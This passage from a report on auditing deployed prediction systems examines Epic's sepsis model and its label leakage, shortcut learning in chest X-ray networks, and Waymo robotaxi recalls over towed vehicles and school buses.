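The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), while issuing alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case. Wong and colleagues also checked when patients received antibiotics. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or about one such patient for every 38 alerts. Patients the model missed may still have been treated, because doctors can recognise sepsis without an alert.

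The two AUC figures differ largely because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used clinical criteria. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis.

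An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that clinicians recognise many septic patients themselves, and that the model is meant to find the harder cases early. By that standard, missing an obvious case matters little, and the most relevant result is that the model found 183 patients who lacked timely antibiotics, though they were only 7% of all sepsis cases and hospitals had to handle a great many alerts to find them.

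### Scores that followed the doctors' suspicions

Later research tested Epic's defence more directly by asking how well the model did before doctors acted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre and changed only the point at which they stopped counting scores:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
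|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture, antibiotics or fluids. If the model uses such orders as inputs, its score rises after the doctor has noticed the problem. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. The order is also a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in past records for a reason that doesn't hold when the model is most needed. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspects some of the model's data encodes clinicians' own suspicions.

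Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because scores calculated earlier also draw on fewer tests and orders. Even so, the bottom row is the strongest evidence against Epic's defence, because the model ranked patients no better than chance before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

Results also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original model and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several health conditions. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an audit done elsewhere applies to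 its own patients.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022, changing both the model and what it predicted. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new model consists of gradient-boosted trees, the kind Rotterdam used, and hospitals train it on their own records. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction.

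Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's updated sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores issued before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis, the updated model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

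The new version predicts better than the old one but is harder to read. Better labels and local training may account for much of the improvement, so it does not prove that the task needed a complex model. A fair test of Rudin's argument for simple models would train a readable model locally on the same labels.

Alerts remained a burden. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at some point in their stay. Staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers evaluate only one score per patient, such as the highest. This can make a model look more useful than it seems to a nurse who receives every alert.

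The headline figures also leave out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour when no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded people who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

### A wrong target and a weak prediction

The care score predicted its target well, but the target was a poor measure of need. The original sepsis model predicted clinically defined sepsis much less well than Epic's figures suggested. Epic also used a proxy target, billing codes, which partly explains why its own tests looked better.

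Reading the models would have helped an auditor find only one of the faults. Wong, Currey and colleagues say the original sepsis model probably performed poorly in part because it used antibiotics as an input. An auditor with a list of inputs could have noticed the antibiotics and suspected leakage before examining any patient records. The care score's inputs contained no such clue, because past illness and spending are natural predictors of future spending.

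The two audits used similar evidence:

| | Care-management score | Original sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| **Data needed** | Scores, costs, diagnoses, test results and patients' race | Scores, clinical signs of sepsis, and the times of scores and treatment |
| **Who held the data** | The hospital, with similar national data at the manufacturer | The hospital |
| **Time in use before the study appeared** | At least six years, as the earliest scores date from 2013 | About three years, from its release in 2018 |

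Both research teams relied on a hospital that had scores and outcomes for the same patients. A patient or an outside regulator with black-box access could have submitted invented records to either model and seen the scores, but could not have learned what later happened to real patients.

The care score's manufacturer confirmed the fault with records it already held, but only after outsiders had told it what to look for. A lack of data therefore does not explain why the fault lasted so long. On the sepsis model, Wong and colleagues complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents", in a passage quoted by McKnight's Senior Living. A hospital that saw only Epic's figures had no independent evidence to check them against.

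### The case for auditing outcomes

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* argues that organisations can audit a system even if they don't understand how it works inside. The auditor first asks who could be hurt and how, then finds a way to monitor for each harm. The consultancy ORCAA does this with an "ethical matrix", which has a row for each group of people and a column for each concern. For a sepsis alert, one row might be patients whose infections doctors tend to miss, and another might be nurses who have to answer false alarms.

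This approach can reveal a bad target in an opaque system, which a faithful explanation cannot. It works for secret and complex models, and the same test can be used after the owner replaces the model. Researchers could compare the two versions of Epic's model on the same patients even though one was a weighted sum and the other a collection of trees.

The auditor still has to choose the right comparison. ORCAA's fairness test compares people who are alike in the factors a decision may legitimately consider. The care score passes if the auditor treats expected cost as the legitimate factor, because Black and white patients with the same forecast receive the same treatment, but it fails if the factor is illness. Both results come from the same patient records, and choosing between cost and illness is a judgement about what the programme is for.

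### When the harm comes first and the records change

An audit of a system already in use comes after the system has affected people. Hospitals had been selecting patients by predicted cost for years by the time Obermeyer and colleagues published. Some of this delay is avoidable, because a hospital can score old records before it uses a model, or run the model silently, so that staff never see the scores. Cost and illness could have been compared in old records before the score affected anyone. But a silent test cannot show how staff will respond to alerts, and switching off a model for a test may be unsafe once care depends on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both sepsis models silently, but their hospitals relied on the alerts.

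Outcomes can also be missing from the records. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only after staff order a culture and antibiotics, so someone whose sepsis nobody treats is never counted. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors treat 80 of them. If the model flags 48 of those 80 and none of the other 20, the records will show that it caught 60% of cases, when it caught 48%. An auditor most needs to find the patients whom both the doctors and the model missed. Rotterdam's training records had a similar gap, because they covered only people the city had investigated.

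The same problem may affect the care-management study. A patient needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so people with poor access to care may look healthier in the records than they are. If so, the true difference in illness was larger than one chronic condition.

A model's own alerts can change the outcomes that auditors use to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which count toward the definition of sepsis, so the alert looks correct. An alert can also lead to treatment that prevents organ damage, so the patient never meets the definition and a useful alert looks like a false alarm. The first effect raises the model's measured accuracy and the second lowers it, and auditors cannot tell from the final records which is larger.

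Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for the first effect and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed significantly after the hospitals introduced the new model. This is only partly reassuring, because the hospitals had previously used alerts from the old model, which could have inflated the earlier rates too. The risk was smaller for the care score. Only 1.3% of the study's observations were of people enrolled in the programme, and Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks to rule out a large effect on the health measures they used.

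*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compares deaths, long stays, antibiotic use and sepsis rates in one healthcare system before and after Epic's alerts went live. Deaths are harder to relabel than diagnoses such as sepsis. The comparison addresses what matters most to patients, whether the alerts help. But staffing, infections and the mix of patients can also change between the two periods, so a fall in deaths alone would not show that the alerts caused it.

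Outcomes alone rarely reveal the cause of a fault. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the disparity because they knew the care score's inputs and target, and they note that researchers without this information can only guess at the cause. A model can also stay in use after its faults are found. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

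## Chest X-ray networks that read the hospital instead of the lung

An auditor with a list of the old sepsis model's inputs could have noticed the antibiotics and become suspicious. An X-ray network has no such list, because its input is a grid of pixels. Those pixels show the patient's lungs, but also the letters that staff place in the corner, the position of the shoulders and the edges of the picture. The network may use any of these, and even an auditor with all its weights cannot look up which ones it does use.

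Several networks built to detect lung disease relied partly on signs of where an image came from. These signs are shortcuts, like the antibiotic orders in the sepsis records.

### How a hospital can predict a disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers also trained a network to identify an image's source, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

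A network that can recognise the hospital can predict pneumonia without examining the lungs. Of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, about 91% of those with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose someone picks one image of each kind at random and guesses that the one from Mount Sinai shows pneumonia. The guess is right in 0.91 × 0.80, or about 73%, of pairs. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and a coin toss is right half the time. The AUC, which is the chance of ranking the sick patient above the healthy one, is therefore:

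0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they applied this rule to their test images. A network trained on both hospitals scored higher, but mainly when the test mixed the two:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training images | 0.815 |

Recognising the hospital cannot help a network rank patients within a single hospital, so its score falls when the test covers only one hospital. An auditor can compare the scores from single-hospital and multi-hospital tests with black-box access and a record of where each image came from.

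To check the cause, the researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept pneumonia at 5% of patients in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test images from the two hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network scored higher on the two hospitals' test images but not in Indiana.

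Training produces this result because it rewards any feature that reduces the average error, medically relevant or not. If the developers test the network on images held out from the same dataset, the hospital predicts the disease there too, so the shortcut also raises the test score.

### COVID-19 images from separate collections

In 2020, many developers made this problem almost as bad as it could be by taking their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore also separated the sick from the healthy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt and audited such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2021.

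The researchers trained networks on two datasets. The first imitated those that earlier developers had used, and the second drew on hospitals in a single region:

| | Source of images without COVID-19 | Source of images with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| **First dataset** | 112,120 images from the NIH | 408 images from scientific papers and websites, 312 of them showing COVID-19 |
| **Second dataset** | 96,270 images from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 images from several hospitals in the same regional system |

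They tested each network on images it had not seen, first from its own sources and then from the other dataset:

| Training data | AUC, same sources | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **First dataset** | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| **Second dataset** | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over chance on X-rays from new hospitals, and the second lost about 60%. The high scores in the middle column are poor evidence that either network learned to recognise the disease. On the first dataset, a rule that identified only the source of each image would have had an AUC above 0.999.

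DeGrave and colleagues expected the second dataset to contain fewer shortcuts. But 58% of its COVID-19 images were front-to-back views, compared with under 5% of the others. Radiographers often use that view for patients too ill to stand for the usual one.

The researchers also considered other explanations for the fall. Labels could have meant different things in the two datasets, since published images tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. It also remained with simpler models, so the fault did not depend on using the most complex network.

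Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that developers had published instructions for building their networks instead of the trained networks. Because the same instructions can produce different networks, the researchers built and audited hundreds of variations. They had full access to these copies, but not to the developers' own networks. Their results are strong evidence about the method, but a particular developer's network could have been better or worse.

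The researchers did not need a case of patient harm to find the fault. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave judged clinical use of these models "rare or nonexistent". At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

### Why a radiologist would not think to test for it

A radiologist looking for COVID-19 checks for cloudy areas in both lungs. The letter R or L on the image only marks the patient's right or left side. If someone changed the R's typeface, the radiologist would read the lungs the same way and might not notice.

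DeGrave and colleagues made a similar change by swapping the markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. For the patient without the disease, the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. This is a non-human error, a mistake on a case that a competent person would find easy, because a person can simply ignore the marker.

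People tend to design tests around the mistakes they know. An auditor who consulted radiologists might collect images with faint disease, old scars or poor exposure, and the network might do well on all of them. The radiologists would probably not suggest images that differ only in the typeface of the letter on a marker. Their own hospital uses the same markers for everyone, so they have little reason to connect the letter with disease.

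Even a shortcut based on a real pattern can mislead a doctor. DeGrave gives the example of a network that detects that a patient is elderly and predicts COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. A doctor who had already considered the patient's age and took the prediction as a finding about the lungs would count age twice.

### Testing at other hospitals

A test at a new hospital can show that a network depends on something peculiar to its training sources, but it can't identify what. The test also needs enough sick patients to give a precise result. The Indiana data contained only 39 images with pneumonia, so the AUC of 0.815 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885.

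Good results at a new hospital can also come from a shortcut that works in both places. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray, which had AUCs of at least 0.94 on the dataset they weren't trained on. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both sites, a network could raise its score at the new one by recognising men. Shoulder position also differed between images of sick and healthy patients, and the difference was similar in both datasets.

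The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. The networks lost about half of their performance at new hospitals. The researchers inferred that shortcuts shared across hospitals explain some of the remaining performance, but did not measure how much.

### Heat maps and swapped markers

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. The COVID-19 audit used a method called Expected Gradients, which compares the image x with many other images x′. For each pixel i, it calculates:

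importance of pixel i = average of (x_i − x′_i) × slope_i

The slope is how fast the network's output changes as pixel i changes, measured at random points on the way from x′ to x. Calculating it this way requires white-box access.

Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted side markers, arrows, the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. To check the method, the researchers replaced the tenth of pixels ranked most important in each of 100 images. This changed the output more than replacing the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

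A heat map shows which areas of an X-ray influence the network, but the auditor still has to work out which feature in those areas it uses. A bright corner could mean that the network responds to the shoulder, a dark border or a letter. The auditor also has to examine many maps. Joseph Janizek, who worked on the study, warned that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays.

The researchers compared the marker swap with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Only four of the random swaps raised the prediction for the healthy patient more than the marker swap did. For the patient with COVID-19, no random swap lowered the prediction as much, but the network still gave a probability of about 99% after the marker swap, so it must have used other evidence too. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by several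 hundred, but the predicted probability stayed below 1%.

These edits need only black-box access, and they give better evidence of cause than a heat map because everything else in the image stays the same. But to make them, the auditor must already suspect the marker or the shoulders.

### Images that change the prediction

Generated images can suggest differences that nobody has thought of. A counterfactual image is a real image altered so that the model gives a different answer. By comparing the two, an auditor can see which changes were enough to reverse the prediction.

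For the COVID-19 audit, the researchers trained one network to make healthy images look like those in the COVID-19 collection and another to do the reverse. Two further networks learned to distinguish real images from generated ones, which pushed the first two to produce convincing results. The training also penalised any difference between an original image and the version that had gone through both changes:

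F(G(x)) ≈ x

Here G adds the appearance of COVID-19 and F removes it. Without this condition, G could replace the patient with someone else.

The generated images had cloudier lungs when G added the disease, which makes medical sense, but they often had different side markers and borders too. This showed how the two collections differed, but not which differences the detector used. The detector usually changed its answer when given the altered images, so the alterations together were enough to affect it. The researchers still needed separate edits to establish the effect of the marker alone.

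Someone with medical knowledge then has to interpret the changes. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited classifiers that try to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. A generative model produced the counterfactual images, and dermatologists described the differences in medical terms. According to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), the method shows where the classifiers use features that dermatologists consider clinically significant and where they do not.

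If a spot becomes darker in the altered image and the surrounding skin becomes pinker, a dermatologist could recognise the first change as relevant to melanoma and question the second. The auditor could then test this new suspicion by changing only the surrounding skin. This approach depends on the generator producing the important change and the expert noticing it, and both could miss a slight change in sharpness.

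### When nobody has named the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation tools reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know what to look for. They planted shortcuts so that they would know the right answer. The tasks were estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and identifying dog breeds.

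In the hand images, for example, the researchers added a hospital tag to every training image of a child at the stage before puberty. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or blurred the background. They then added the shortcut to test images that the model had placed in a different class, and measured how often its answer changed to the planted one:

shortcut score = share of these images that move to the planted class

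A model counted as flawed if this score exceeded 0.85 for a planted shortcut, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

The researchers compared four kinds of heat map, using a similarity measure on which they regarded 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
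| Flawed model's map of a tagged image, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
| Flawed and sound models' maps of an image without the tag | 0.35–0.75 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.46–0.61 |

The first row shows that heat maps can confirm a visible shortcut if the auditor chooses an image that contains it. The last row shows that they can also raise a false alarm, because they partly marked the tag even when the model did not use it. So in the COVID-19 audit, highlighted side markers would have been weak evidence of a shortcut without the swap.

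Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the middle row that heat maps do not reveal an unknown tag. The figures are less clear than that, because with three of the four methods, the flawed model's maps were only weakly similar to the sound model's. But an auditor normally has no sound version to compare against, and would have no obvious reason for concern after seeing only the flawed model's map of an untagged hand. All the methods struggled with the blurred background.

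Another tool, TCAV, measures whether a concept the user chooses affects a prediction. The user supplies example images of the concept, and the tool finds the pattern they produce inside the network. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only for finger joints, the wrist and the forearm bones, the results for flawed and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. A third tool ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It too was useful only if the user began with an image that contained the shortcut.

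The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. Their median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
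|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the flawed model. Heat maps and TCAV lowered its rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and would probably not stop a hospital from buying it. Only people with both a warning and TCAV scores gave it a 2. Radiologists judging X-rays might do better, since they know which parts of an image should matter.

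*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a partial counterargument. It presents a way to compare all types of explanation tool on unknown shortcuts and concludes that some may be effective. But a tool that distinguishes flawed from sound models in an experiment can still leave an auditor unsure what the difference means in a single model.

An auditor can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each detect one shortcut, such as differences in sharpness. If such a model can separate COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Someone must name each shortcut before the method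 can test for it, but these shortcuts can include features that radiologists would never use for a diagnosis.

### Shortcuts in larger medical models

Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network that is trained on a broad collection of images and can be adapted to many tasks. The model converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which a smaller model uses to make a diagnosis. If the representation contains information about which hospital took the image, every diagnostic tool built on it could use that information as a shortcut.

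The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes tests of 20 foundation models for pathology, the study of diseased tissue, on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the patches more strongly by medical centre than by biology. In controlled experiments that paired particular centres with particular labels, greater access to technical cues was associated with more errors.

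Larger models can therefore still have the problem. However, the review warns that a representation may contain information about the hospital without a diagnostic model relying on it. Zech and colleagues found that a network could recognise the hospital, but this would not have proved much without their experiment on pneumonia rates. For most foundation models, auditors still need evidence like that from the pneumonia experiment.

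*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcuts are not confined to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data does not necessarily reduce them. If new images repeat the link between hospital and disease, they strengthen the shortcut. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each hospital contribute images of both sick and healthy patients.

Some shortcuts involve real medical findings. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits chest X-rays to test models that diagnose several conditions at once. Its results suggest that such models may use one condition as a sign of another. For example, a model might predict fluid around the lungs from an enlarged heart, since the two often occur together. A heat map that highlighted the heart could look sensible to a radiologist, even though the model had not found any fluid.

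*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that networks can use subtle image features that are not obvious to humans, as well as visible ones such as chest drains. Doctors use drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a network that relies on drains may find patients who have already been treated and miss those who still need help. A radiologist who saw the drain highlighted could recognise the mistake, but could not do the same for a pattern too faint to see.

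Developers can try to remove information about the hospital. In one experiment that the 2026 review describes, a researcher altered the representations from a pathology model called UNI. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. This is encouraging, but the same method may reduce disease identification more in other settings. Hospitals can differ in how ill their patients are as well as in their equipment, so removing all information about the hospital may also remove information about the disease.

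## Waymo's driverless taxis: rare mistakes repeated by every car

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its software recognises the vehicles and people around the car, predicts where each will go next and plans a path that avoids them. Few people would expect some of its mistakes, and every car that runs the same software can repeat them.

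### A pickup truck towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup truck at an angle. According to Waymo's description, quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024), the tow truck was driving along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and part of the pickup was in the lane to its right. A Waymo car in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

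In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo says a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. A vehicle usually moves in the direction it faces. If someone had been driving this pickup forwards, it would have come towards the cars behind it or crossed out of their lane. Waymo has not disclosed which path the software predicted, but if it predicted that the pickup would leave the lane, that would explain why both cars drove into it.

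A human driver would have seen the tow truck and known that the pickup would follow it, whichever way it faced. Few drivers have seen a truck towed at that angle, but they all understand towing. Even a driver who missed the tow truck could have seen that the pickup was moving steadily along the road and would probably continue. This was therefore a non-human error, like the X-ray network's response to the side marker.

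Waymo updated its cars' software between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. In February it filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Manufacturers usually issue recalls so that owners will bring in their cars for repair. Waymo owned all 444 vehicles, so it used this recall to inform the public of a change it had already made. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E013*, any car with the old software might have collided with a towed vehicle in the same position, as the second collision had already shown.

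### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency knew of only one incident, but it judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

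In Austin, school buses carry cameras that film passing cars. By 20 November, the Austin Independent School District had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

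Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes how the fault worked:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. The software calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. A feature designed to keep the car from obstructing such vehicles told it to move.
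4. The car drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

The feature in the third step, which moves the car aside for a city bus that is trying to pull out, was not new. The fault appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The feature interacted with the new prediction method to produce the fault, much as the inputs to Rotterdam's welfare model interacted. Moving aside for a bus is sensible, so an auditor who tested that feature by itself could reasonably have approved it.

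Waymo's engineers had full access to the software, but they found the fault from how the cars drove. The company's monitoring detected an incident on 22 September, and in October the engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often. Waymo then installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the Austin district had reported more than 10,000 such violations a year before it reduced them. But these drivers have usually failed to notice the bus or are unwilling to wait, whereas the Waymo cars had slowed or stopped for the bus and then moved to avoid obstructing it. An auditor thinking of inattentive drivers would check whether the car detects the bus, and the car would pass that check.

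### Violations after the fix

The Austin district's count of violations kept rising. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint from the district's lawyer that five of the first 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation on 1 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January.

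*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Waymo traced the recalled fault to its August release, so any violation in Atlanta before then must have had another cause. In ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, a Waymo spokesperson also gives a different explanation for the September incident in Atlanta, saying that the car approached from an angle at which the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible.

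An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had yet another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

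Here the software stopped correctly and a person made the mistake. But if every car accepts a single wrong answer, the whole fleet shares the weakness. An auditor who tested only the driving software would miss it, because the weakness is in how the software and the remote staff work together.

Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can trust the company the next time it says it has solved a problem. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

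On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency has not concluded that the fix failed, but the query could lead to a new or wider recall.

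The fix may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. Suppose the cars committed two violations a week for eight weeks before the fix, and one a week for 30 school weeks after it. Then 30 of the 46 violations, or 65%, would have come after the fix, even though the rate had halved. Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March 2026 is also hard to interpret, because citations cover only violations that someone recorded and reported, and few school buses run in summer.

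The NTSB had not published a probable cause either. When it opened its investigation in January 2026, it expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The agency can recommend changes but cannot order them.

### How a rare error becomes material

If a human driver misjudges a towed truck, the next driver makes a separate judgement and will probably get it right. The second Waymo car in Phoenix had the same software as the first and made the same mistake. Cars with the same software have nearly the highest possible error consistency, the degree to which two decision makers err on the same cases.

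An illustrative example shows how much this matters. Suppose a fleet has 2,500 cars, each driving 800 miles a week, so the fleet covers 104 million miles a year. A confusing situation arises once every million miles, and the software gets it wrong every time. A group of human drivers covers the same distance, and each of them gets the situation wrong 1% of the time. The expected number of errors is:

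errors per year = miles per year × situations per mile × chance of error

The fleet makes 104 errors a year, and the human drivers make about one. Any single car meets the situation only about once in 24 years, so an auditor who rode in one car for a year would probably see nothing wrong. If one error in 50 injures someone, the fleet injures about two people a year. A fleet ten times as large would injure about 20, so growth can make the fault material even if the fault in each car stays the same.

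Identical software can produce the same average number of errors as human drivers but concentrate them in rare years. Suppose that only one release in 100 contains this fault and that a new release comes out each year. Over many years, the fleet and the human drivers would both average about one error a year. The human drivers would make about one every year, but the fleet would make 104 in one year out of 100 and none in the rest. An auditor who finds a release free of the fault therefore learns little about the next one.

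The same uniformity makes faults easier to correct. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, and nobody can retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. But an update can also spread a new fault quickly. Waymo installed the August release widely in mid-September, and the first known school-bus incident followed on 22 September.

Shared software can also make many cars fail at once. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo taxis froze and blocked other traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 because a major power failure had put out the traffic lights. This is more serious than one stopped taxi, because several stopped at nearby junctions could delay an ambulance.

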